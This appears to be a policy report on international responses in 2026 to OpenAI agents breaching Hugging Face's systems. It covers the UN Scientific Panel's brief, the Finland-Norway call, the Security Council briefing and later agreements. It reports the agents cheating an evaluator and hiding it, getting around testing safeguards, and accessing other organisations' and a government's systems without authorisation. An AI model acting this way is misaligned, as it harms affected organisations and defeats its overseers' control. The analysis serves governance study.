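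Tucker and colleagues disputed the framing, arguing that the system had not failed. In their view, harmful shortcuts are the logical result when developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways to reach it and enforce few rules. They accused the Panel of shifting the blame from OpenAI to the model. The Panel had explained in a note that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices", but the critics thought it ignored this note, for example by writing that some agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward" to benefit the group.

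Their best point is that an agent's messages are model-generated text and may not show what caused its behaviour. The Panel itself had written in July that a model's stated reasoning is useful only if it is faithful to what the model is doing. Its claims about the agents' motives are therefore weaker than its account of their actions. The breach is established however people interpret the messages.

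Tucker and colleagues also objected to the remedies, because they thought the Panel concentrated on alignment and technical controls at the expense of liability. The Panel accepted that civil liability is an established way to make those responsible pay for unsafe activity, but it saw difficulties in proving causation, defining reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one firm. It also discussed what insurers might do. Tucker and colleagues argued that corporate misbehaviour already justified action, without relying on a contested account of catastrophe.

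They are probably right about this incident. Scientific American reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal data sets at Hugging Face, and that the company had at that point found no evidence of changes to its public models. A court can set compensation for damage of that size. The Panel's doubt about losses too large for one firm applies to much worse cases, where compensation would come too late or be impossible to pay.

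The Panel had already conceded much of the critics' factual case. Its press release gives "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" as both the default interpretation of the incident and the immediate lesson. The Panel does not say who overlooked them, the kind of omission Tucker and colleagues complained about, but it did not present the breach as a purely technical mystery.

Better security would have removed the third condition, the permissive environment, and could well have prevented the breach. But weak security does not explain why agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The critics' own explanation, that the agents had a fixed goal and no legitimate way to reach it, is close to what researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI chose the training, the test and the network, so the misalignment in this case resulted from the company's conduct, and the two are not competing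 explanations.

Whether a careful company could have avoided the problem remains in dispute. If it could, liability and ordinary security engineering may be enough. If training gives agents unintended goals even at careful companies, those measures will reduce the damage without removing the cause. Bengio said that misaligned goals had also been observed in other cases. Tucker and colleagues replied, in effect, that similar reports from other laboratories show more bad testing and an eagerness to advertise powerful models. One incident at one company can't settle the question. Saxe, an outside expert interviewed by Scientific American, partly agreed with both sides. He thought better planning could have limited the breach, but called it an inflection point because models had become powerful enough for a failed evaluation to damage real systems.

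### A definition without developers

Salvaggio (2026) had raised a related objection in July, two months before the brief, in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He argued that the preliminary report defines AI in a way that leaves out the people who make it. He traced the change through the definitions of the OECD and the European Union's AI Act.

| Definition | Where objectives come from | Whether people design the system |
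|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined objectives" | Yes, "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit objectives" | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit objectives" | Yes, "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| Scientific Panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Panel described AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" and that learn from experience represented by data. Salvaggio thought equating data with experience made software sound human and steered policy towards what a system can do and away from who built it to do that. He also noticed the Panel mostly used language models as examples of harm and other kinds of AI as examples of benefit.

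Salvaggio's comparison is accurate, and it matters because legislators copy definitions, as the AI Act did in closely following the OECD's wording. A law based on the Panel's version might make it hard to identify who is responsible for a system. But he exaggerates in arguing that the definition undermines much of the report. He quotes the report's statement that the main drivers of harm are "design and deployment decisions", and the Panel also wrote that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release. A clause naming developers would have fixed the definition without changing any of the findings on loss of control.

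### Bengio's influence and the Panel's procedure

Salvaggio also saw Bengio's views in the definition, and argued that warnings about existential risk serve as free advertising for the industry. Bengio held firm views before he became co-chair. He had testified to the Security Council in 2025 and signed the call for red lines. That December, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) named "loss of control to rogue AIs" as one of three new kinds of catastrophic risk.

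The July report's sources show Bengio's influence. The Panel cited the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) for its account of alignment and for the evidence dilemma. Bengio chaired that report, which grew out of Britain's 2023 summit, and two of its senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN Panel. More than 100 experts contributed to it and 29 countries nominated advisers, so it was not simply Bengio's opinion. The Panel thus drew on the work of the British summit process, although Britain had been reluctant to create the Panel.

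Other evidence suggests that the Panel did not just adopt its co-chair's position. Bengio had said in May that most members worried much more about current harms, and the July report fits that description, with long passages on jobs, languages, disinformation and children. Bengio's views did not change between July and September, but by September the Panel had a real incident to examine. The brief is also more restrained than Bengio. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports his warning that extinction could happen within a decade, whereas the Panel gave no date or probability. Bengio probably helped make loss of control the subject of the first brief, and his colleagues probably limited its claims.

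The Panel's procedure does not allow a firmer answer. The members affirmed a "broad consensus" on the July report, but none had to endorse every point. The press release for the brief attributes the findings to the Panel as a whole and quotes two members, but does not name the drafters or mention a vote. The UN secretariat supports the work but does not direct it, and the findings need no UN approval. This protects the Panel from governments, but it also means nobody outside the Panel had to check the text. Tony Oweke wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The UN's most detailed statement on loss of control therefore appeared in the less scrutinized of the Panel's two formats, as an advance unedited version.

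Tucker and colleagues counted the Panel's "structural opacity" among their four main concerns, and others had questioned its independence. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* pointed out that three high-income governments and a private fund based on technology wealth pay for a body that warns about concentrated power. For comparison, it noted that the European Medicines Agency publishes members' interests in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close links between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

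Such links would not make the findings wrong, and it is hard to tell which way they would bias them. The brief embarrassed OpenAI, but it may also have made the company's models look powerful, if Salvaggio is right about advertising. A public register like the European Medicines Agency's would let readers judge for themselves.

The Panel can review its conclusions more thoroughly in its next annual report, due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges the Dialogue's new co-chairs to use the Panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" when they plan the meeting. The co-chairs in Geneva left loss of control out of the main conclusions. If the new co-chairs follow the Center's advice, governments will find it harder to do the same.

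## Finland and Norway's call for control of frontier AI, September 2026

On 21 September 2026, the day the Scientific Panel released its brief, 22 political leaders asked companies, governments and the UN to bring the most capable AI models under firmer control. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, led the effort. Until then, governments had mostly raised loss of control at the UN one at a time. The leaders made their request in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a text of about one page.

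The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. This description matches what OpenAI's agents had done that summer, although the leaders named no company. They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but did not mention misalignment, superintelligence or extinction. A government could therefore sign in response to these incidents even if it doubted the more extreme forecasts.

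### A dinner in Rovaniemi

Støre's concern came from warnings by the heads of AI companies about their own products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), a Norwegian news report of 16 September, names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among those who had issued them. Støre said that if three heads of arms companies had admitted they were losing control of what they made, governments would have stepped in. A week earlier, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. More than 1,000 AI workers in the United States had also signed an appeal to slow down. Støre was already phoning colleagues abroad and planned to raise the subject at the General Assembly.

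The idea of a joint statement came up at a dinner of European leaders in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland, about a week before publication. The Arctic was on the agenda, but Støre and Stubb left with an agreement to lead an appeal on AI, according to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026). They then spent a week seeking signatures by phone. Støre spoke to Secretary-General Guterres, who welcomed the plan, and was travelling to Canada the day before publication to discuss it with Prime Minister Mark Carney.

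The leaders' statement contains no definitions, numbers or dates, probably because there was only a week to agree on the text with twenty governments. The Global Digital Compact, by comparison, took almost 17 months from the close of written submissions to its adoption.

### Testing before release

The leaders asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Companies would also have to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. This responds to a problem the Scientific Panel identified in July, that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models.

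The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because a company can drop a rule it sets for itself. Testing is usually called mandatory when a law requires it, and the leaders did not promise to pass one. They also did not say who decides whether an evaluator is qualified, how much access is enough, or what should happen to a model that fails.

The timing of the tests is a bigger problem. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face during training and testing, so a requirement to test models before release would not have prevented the breach. Outside evaluators might have noticed that the agents' restrictions were weak, but only if OpenAI had involved them early and shown them the test environment as well as the model.

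### Common standards and incident reports

The leaders of twenty countries wanted common standards and more transparency from governments and regional organisations, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". Safety organisations had been asking the UN for incident reporting since 2023.

This request depends less on the United States and China than the others do, because the signatories could start sharing reports among themselves. But few frontier developers are based in their countries, and the signatories would hear about an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory only if the company or its government disclosed it. The leaders did not say whether a near miss during training would count as serious.

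They also asked governments to make sure countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. They wrote that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. These lines probably made it easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign.

### What "explore" commits governments to

In their most ambitious request, the leaders asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

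Governments that signed supported exploring the institution but did not promise to create it, join it, pay for it or admit its inspectors. A study or a few meetings would satisfy the request. The leaders set no deadline and did not say which body should do the exploring. They also asked states to build on existing mechanisms, so a reluctant government could argue that the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue were sufficient. The AGI experts who reported to former General Assembly presidents in 2025 were slightly more specific, asking the Assembly itself to study the feasibility of a UN agency.

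The institution might not be very powerful even if states created it. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or publishing methods for others to use. If AI crossed a threshold, the institution would call a meeting, but nothing in the text would let it order a developer to stop. The leaders did not say what the thresholds should be or who would set them.

An automatic meeting would still be useful because the experts on AGI had found no government willing to request a special session of the General Assembly. With a trigger agreed beforehand, no government would have to request one.

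Some accounts made the request sound stronger than it was. In the Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Stubb urged UN members to act to establish international bodies with these powers, and he left out the word "explore". A summary by the Norwegian news agency NTB kept the idea of exploring but said the institution would summon states that cross the limits. The public broadcaster NRK published that summary in Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*. In the English text, states would meet once AI reached a certain level, whoever had built it.

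Støre compared AI with nuclear technology and praised the International Atomic Energy Agency, but in remarks published by Digi.no, he left open whether the work would go forward in the UN or regionally. He pointed out that France was developing ideas in the G7, where any agreement would include the United States.

### Who signed and who did not

According to the President of the Republic of Finland, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed the call when it was published. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Foreign ministers represented Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

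| Region | Countries on the list of 21 September 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic states | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway | 6 |
| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain | 5 |
| Türkiye and Central Asia | Kazakhstan, Türkiye | 2 |
| Gulf | Bahrain, United Arab Emirates | 2 |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa | 2 |
| Asia-Pacific | Australia, Singapore | 2 |
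| North America | Canada | 1 |

The published names support the official figure of 20 countries, but later counts were higher. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September, and the Future of Life Institute wrote of 22 countries two days later. The number may have grown, because the statement was open to new signatures. But counting Finland's two signatures as two countries also gives 21, and adding the Commission makes 22.

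Eleven of the twenty countries are in the first two rows of the table, and none of the twenty is in Latin America or South Asia. Support was not only Western, since Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates belong to the G77, but five members cannot speak for a bloc of 134. The United Arab Emirates had warned against overregulation in 2023, and Canada had worried in 2024 about the number of new UN bodies, but both were now willing to explore another one.

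The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to Stanciuc. Russia was also missing from the first list of signatories, so the list included no permanent member of the Security Council. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because institutions in those two countries produce most notable AI models. Both governments set out their objections to international control at the Security Council that week.

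Britain's absence is more surprising, since it had warned the General Assembly about loss of control three years earlier. Its new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Britain may have preferred a process it would lead, as it had with its 2023 summit.

### The charge that the call had no force

Norwegian critics soon questioned what the statement could achieve. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, said in an NRK report that it contained no treaty, obligation or sanctions (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). He called it a promise to want to make rules. He thought politicians knew they had no power over American companies but needed to show they were acting.

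Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, said Støre's signature does not determine what an American company researches or develops. He supported regulation and thought such appeals might help in the long run, but said the race between companies was happening now. He also complained that Europe was regulating when it should be innovating.

NRK asked Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's minister for digitalisation, what an appeal changes. He replied that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the most advanced research.

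Langford is right about the law, and Goodwin is right that the signatories can't direct research in California. But the signatories have power over what companies sell in their own countries. Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia are valuable markets, and together with the European Commission they could make outside testing a condition of doing business there. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) threatened this, but the leaders did not.

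### The Future of Life Institute's demands

FLI responded twice in the following week. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed the calls for slower development and coordination in Aguirre (2026), *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. He said the urgency required practical solutions and listed four measures that every country should immediately adopt and enforce. Mark Brakel, FLI's policy director, then replied directly to the leaders in Brakel (2026), *We must pressure AI companies*.

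| Subject | The leaders' call | FLI's demands |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to build or release | Testing and independent evaluation before release | A licence before development and another before release |
| A company that fails the requirements | Not addressed | Exclusion from the market |
| Harm caused by a system | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Liability for companies and criminal liability for executives |
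| The most dangerous capabilities | A possible institution convenes states | A halt to their development |
| Checking compliance | A possible institution enables verification | Investment in verification through hardware |

FLI had become much bolder since March 2023, when it asked the UN for more safety research and did not mention superintelligence. It also addressed enforcement, which most earlier proposals had avoided. A company that could not meet a country's safety requirements would lose its customers there. A government could impose such requirements without waiting for a treaty, but its own businesses would lose the product too, and a small country acting alone might not persuade the company to change.

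The licence would be hard to put into practice because companies would have to "guarantee that systems are controllable and safe" before they started building. Nobody yet knows how to do that for a frontier agent, which is also a problem for the certificate that the experts on AGI had proposed. A strict licensing authority would therefore have to refuse every application. FLI might be content with that result, but governments should know that they would be agreeing to something close to a ban.

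The two sides differed most on a halt. Aguirre wanted to stop the development of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Stubb saw three options, listed in the Norwegian press release as competing, cooperating or slowing development, and said cooperation was the best. Støre said the most advanced models should develop at a pace that lets people keep control, but the leaders did not include this in their text.

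Four days after Aguirre called for a halt to recursive self-improvement, Brakel asked countries to press companies to limit their use of it until researchers had made it safe, as the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged. A limit is easier to negotiate than a halt, but both require a definition of recursive self-improvement. Leading developers already use AI to write most of their code, and neither FLI statement explained how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from ordinary programming help.

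Brakel said that an international institution and the on-site safety inspectors proposed by Amodei and Altman would be an excellent first step. He warned governments not to offer companies protection from liability in return. He also wanted more money for hardware that could verify compliance with a future agreement between the United States and China. This was the easiest of FLI's requests for the signatories to grant, since they could fund the research without permission from either country.

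Dowden told the General Assembly in 2023 that companies cannot manage the risks of AI alone, so Brakel exaggerated in saying that heads of state had recognised this "for the first time".

### From New York to Paris

The initiators continued the work in smaller groups. In October, Urke (2026) reported in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* that Norway's government was drafting a new AI safety strategy, while researchers warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats.

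On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted leaders, company heads and researchers at the Élysée Palace. About 50 people took part, in Paris or by video, and some of them signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which lists Finland and Norway's September call among the efforts that had prepared the way.

Six countries signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France had signed in September. The other fifteen of the original twenty countries, including Germany, Singapore and both African signatories, did not sign, although the declaration remained open to them. Macron did, however, persuade ten companies to sign, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Four civil society organisations also signed, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

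The signatories in Paris were more explicit about the danger than the leaders had been in September. They agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on the risks of growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold test methods and results.

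The signatories committed to safety standards "across the model lifecycle", with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation. The commitment could cover training, which testing before release would miss, but how much it requires of a company depends on how strict the national authority is. The United States, home to Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

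According to Stanciuc, the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the declaration set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, said the declaration lacked effective enforcement. CeSIA had sought such limits when it helped lead the Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025. The lack of limits also matters for the September call, because an institution can't convene states over a threshold that hasn't been set.

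Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share knowledge about the risks of advanced AI systems and how to test them. The two governments would also look for ways to make international rules on AI more compatible. The statement creates no legal obligations and does not mention the September call, which Norway had helped initiate.

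The proposed international institution needs more than these smaller agreements. Any of the twenty governments could propose a General Assembly resolution asking for a study of it, or raise it in the coming review of the Global Digital Compact. A simple majority can pass such a resolution without the United States or China, but inspectors could enter a laboratory in either country only with that government's consent.

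## AI company heads and states at the Security Council, September 2026

The Security Council met on 23 September 2026, two days after the leaders' call, and the United States and China explained their views on international control. France, which held the presidency that month, called the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three American AI companies briefed the members. Sam Altman of OpenAI came in person. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face took part remotely, as The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) had announced.

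*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that governments by then had more than one incident to consider. In its forensic timeline, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days in July. OpenAI had confirmed that its agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a software package service. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. On the day of the meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Because an American company's agent had reached a foreign government's data, the Council had a better reason to discuss loss of control than it had in 2023.

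### What the briefers asked for

Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The fullest account of the company heads' requests is Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei said the two main dangers were people using AI to develop biological weapons and capabilities growing faster than developers' ability to control them. He also spoke of AI's benefits, citing an Anthropic discovery that might be useful in gene therapy.

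Amodei suggested that states begin with narrow agreements everyone can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They would also need evaluation and verification systems to find out what a frontier model can do and check whether others were keeping their promises. He wanted common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying states of incidents that matter for global security.

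The hard part of banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons would be verifying compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has outlawed these weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors because states have never agreed on how to check compliance. Verifying an AI ban would require examining the models, and a few companies hold the most capable ones.

Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He told members that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for fast, accurate reporting of incidents. He also wanted secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to warn each other of new vulnerabilities.

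Altman's condition for building a system is hard to meet, because nobody has yet worked out how to keep more capable agents controllable. But a company that judges its own evidence can always decide that it is strong enough. Altman did say that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments should shape them.

Delangue spoke as the head of the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into. He wanted stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosing AI incidents, and suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Critics of the Scientific Panel's brief considered the reason for the agents' behavior unproven, and such records would help outsiders find it. The records might also show attackers how to repeat the intrusion, so a company would probably have to remove some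 details or limit who could read them.

Delangue disagreed with the other briefers about the main danger. He saw it as the "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers might have better systems than defenders, and a few companies or countries better systems than everyone else. He recommended open-source tools to spread capabilities and control more widely. He also warned that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were human frighten the public and should not drive decisions. Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

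Bengio made the most demanding requests. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, before training begins, as well as safe to deploy. The leaders' call had asked for tests only before release. Bengio also wanted governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance, as they do for other dangerous technologies. These were his own proposals, not the Scientific Panel's.

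| Request | Briefers who made it |
|---|---|
| Reporting or disclosure of AI incidents | Bengio, Altman, Amodei, Delangue |
| Common standards for testing or measuring models | Altman, Amodei |
| Strong evidence of safety before building a system | Bengio, Altman |
| Verification of states' commitments | Amodei |
| A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei |
| Licences and liability insurance | Bengio |
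| Sharing of full agent traces, and more open-source AI | Delangue |

All four wanted incident reporting. Safety organisations had first asked the UN for it in 2023, and human rights groups supported it in Geneva in July 2026. Bengio added that reporting needs a common definition of an incident, which the leaders' call had not included.

### Companies that ask for rules

Many people distrust companies that warn about their own products, and one suspicion is that the warnings are advertising, since a system that might threaten humanity must be impressive. Bengio told the Council that he understood why people suspected a marketing stunt, but that many independent experts had validated the agents' behaviour. He is right about the behaviour. Hugging Face traced the intrusion on its own systems, and the outside evaluator METR investigated it. But this evidence does not show whether the next generation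 of models will be catastrophic, and a company could still exaggerate that part of the warning.

Another suspicion is that the companies want rules that suit them. A company that helps write a testing standard can steer it towards tests its own models already pass. Tests also cost money, and OpenAI can afford them more easily than a new competitor can. Press accounts give this suspicion some support. They report that Altman and Amodei asked for standards, reporting and verification, and that only Bengio asked for licences and compulsory insurance, the two measures most likely to cost their companies money. Jack Clark of Anthropic had also asked the Council for tests in 2023 but did not propose a licence. Delangue had an interest too, because his company runs a platform for sharing models and would gain from wider use of open-source AI.

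A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and self-interest explains some of these proposals poorly. Incident reporting would have exposed OpenAI's failures more than anyone else's that summer. Delangue, whose company was the victim, wanted it as much as Altman did, and so did human rights groups that sold no models. Self-interest is a more convincing explanation for common standards, because a standard without a penalty would let companies claim official approval with little effort.

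Distrust of the companies is also a reason for stricter rules. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, said the almost daily incidents showed that companies "cannot be trusted to self-regulate". Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, told the Council that the company heads themselves said governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said. Governments could accept the warning and still write the tests without the companies, or appoint evaluators whom the companies do not pay.

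Bengio was less willing to accept the companies' account of the race between them. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) noted that Amodei and Altman had both called for slower development. Companies often say they can't slow down because their rivals wouldn't. Bengio replied that the race resulted from their own choices: "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can." This is partly fair. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers, but two leading companies that both want a slower pace could at least propose terms to each other. Competition law might make them careful about doing so without a government's approval. Bengio told governments not to count on the companies to restrain themselves, which is why he wanted licences.

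### France's case for the Council

France had to explain why AI safety belonged in the Security Council, a question Russia had raised at the first meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI gives more people expert knowledge in cyber, biological and chemical fields, which they may use for harm. This brings AI within the Council's responsibility for international peace and security. But the argument concerns misuse, and the meeting was also supposed to deal with loss of control. The Australian incident would have been a better example of loss of control, because an agent can cross a border and enter a government's systems without any hostile state or armed group behind it.

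Barrot compared the moment with the dawn of the atomic age and said the international community "must now regulate AI", as it had regulated the atom. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua (尚 and 谭, 2026), quoted him as saying that developers should not increase AI's capabilities faster than people can understand, evaluate and control the risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism to govern AI.

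Nuclear inspections are an encouraging precedent because Cold War rivals agreed to them. But inspectors can count fuel rods and measure enriched uranium, whereas a company can copy a trained model in hours. Common rules for AI would therefore need new inspection methods, including ways to test a model that may detect that it is being tested.

### The American case against global governance

President Trump had rejected global control of AI in the General Assembly the day before, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, presented a more restrained version of that position to the Council. Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain AI with a new global governance structure, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wanted allies and partners to share in the benefits of American technology.

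There are good arguments for this position. A global regulator might take years to set up, and by then its rules could be out of date. Its inspectors would see trade secrets that rival states want. A government that hosts most of the leading companies can act faster through its own laws. In June 2026, the United States had ordered Anthropic, without consulting anyone, to suspend foreigners' access to a model.

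But the briefers' most common requests did not require a global regulator. Governments could agree on an incident-reporting form or testing methods and let each country apply them. Only Amodei's verification system would clearly need access across borders. Kratsios treated cooperation as a step towards global governance, so members learned little about which measures the United States could accept.

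The American government did accept some cooperation. The Center on International Cooperation listed a narrow US-China deal on AI incidents among that week's developments. According to AsiaOne, China's president, Xi Jinping, was on his way to Washington for a state visit while the Council met. The deal covers the two countries where most frontier developers work. Australia, or any other country that an agent reaches, would still depend on what the two governments decide to pass on.

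### China's objection to blocs

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned countries against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and forcing others to take sides. China had made much the same complaint about exclusive clubs in 2023. Fu said that every country should be free to choose the AI it wants, and accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He did not oppose global rules. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) contrasted China's call for shared global governance with the American rejection of it.

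Unlike a licence run by a group of rich countries, a rule that all states write together could meet Fu's objection. Many developing countries share his concern, because a testing scheme could become a way to decide who may buy advanced models. In their call, the leaders had tried to reassure these countries by promising that stronger oversight would not widen the gap in access.

Fu also asked countries to promote open-source models, which is China's own approach. Delangue wanted much the same for different reasons. Open models would let poorer countries use and adapt AI without depending on a foreign supplier, and outsiders can study them. But they are hard to reconcile with the "pause button" that China asked for in 2023, since nobody can recall a published model. A scheme that allowed open-source frontier models would have to identify dangerous ones before publication.

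### Russia, the elected members and the outcome

Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that the first step in reducing the risks was to keep people in control of how AI works. According to 尚 and 谭, he then said that each state should decide on those controls itself, and that international dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Under a consensus rule, any government could block a common standard. Russia had moved from questioning whether the Council should discuss AI to accepting the aim of human control, but it still opposed any authority above the state, a position close to that of the United States.

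Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, called for faster action, saying that governments must not allow "the cost of today's hesitation to become tomorrow's catastrophe". Liberia has no frontier developers and was not on the first list of signatories to the leaders' call, so his remark is a sign that concern had spread beyond the governments that organised the call.

AsiaOne and Xinhua quote the five permanent members and Liberia, six of the Council's fifteen members. Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia are not quoted, but they had signed the leaders' call two days earlier, which is the best guide to their positions. The two outlets' reports do not cover the positions of Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia.

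The meeting was a briefing, and neither Xinhua report mentions a resolution or an agreed statement. France would have had little chance of passing a binding text, because two permanent members had rejected supranational controls and either could have vetoed it. A presidential statement, which needs the agreement of all fifteen members, would have been just as hard to get. A limited text on incident reporting was more promising, since the United States and China had already accepted such reporting between themselves in some form.

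On 24 November the Council returned to an older subject, the effect of AI and drones on conflict, and Secretary-General Guterres again spoke against "killer robots", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain accepted the warning more fully than any other permanent member except France. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had told the General Assembly on 22 September that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" on global AI standards. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian report of the speech, lists among his reasons Britain's alliance with the United States, its ties with the European Union and its work with China, India and Brazil. On 23 September, Miliband told the Council that controlling AI would be central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies.

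B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) quotes Burnham as wanting common principles and standards that provide "transparency and access". He added detail on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. He warned that companies might soon develop AI with little or no human involvement, so that systems could improve themselves in ways nobody fully understood. His answer was a "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out as four guardrails:

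- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail covers misalignment and loss of control, which Britain had left out of nearly everything it told the UN in 2023 and 2024. The next two match what the company heads had asked for in New York. Burnham did not say what should happen when the experts find that a developer has failed. Britain's AI Security Institute was to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries.

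The government also had economic aims. In a written parliamentary answer of 27 November, the Foreign Office said Britain wanted to address the most critical risks "to drive adoption and enable growth". It promised the full list of G20 priorities after the Miami summit.

As in 2023, Britain chose a forum outside the UN that it would lead. The G20 is a better choice than the earlier summit in one respect, because its members include the African Union and the European Union as well as 19 countries, which gives many more governments at least an indirect voice. Most countries in Asia and Latin America still have none. The United States and China are both members, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs both on board.

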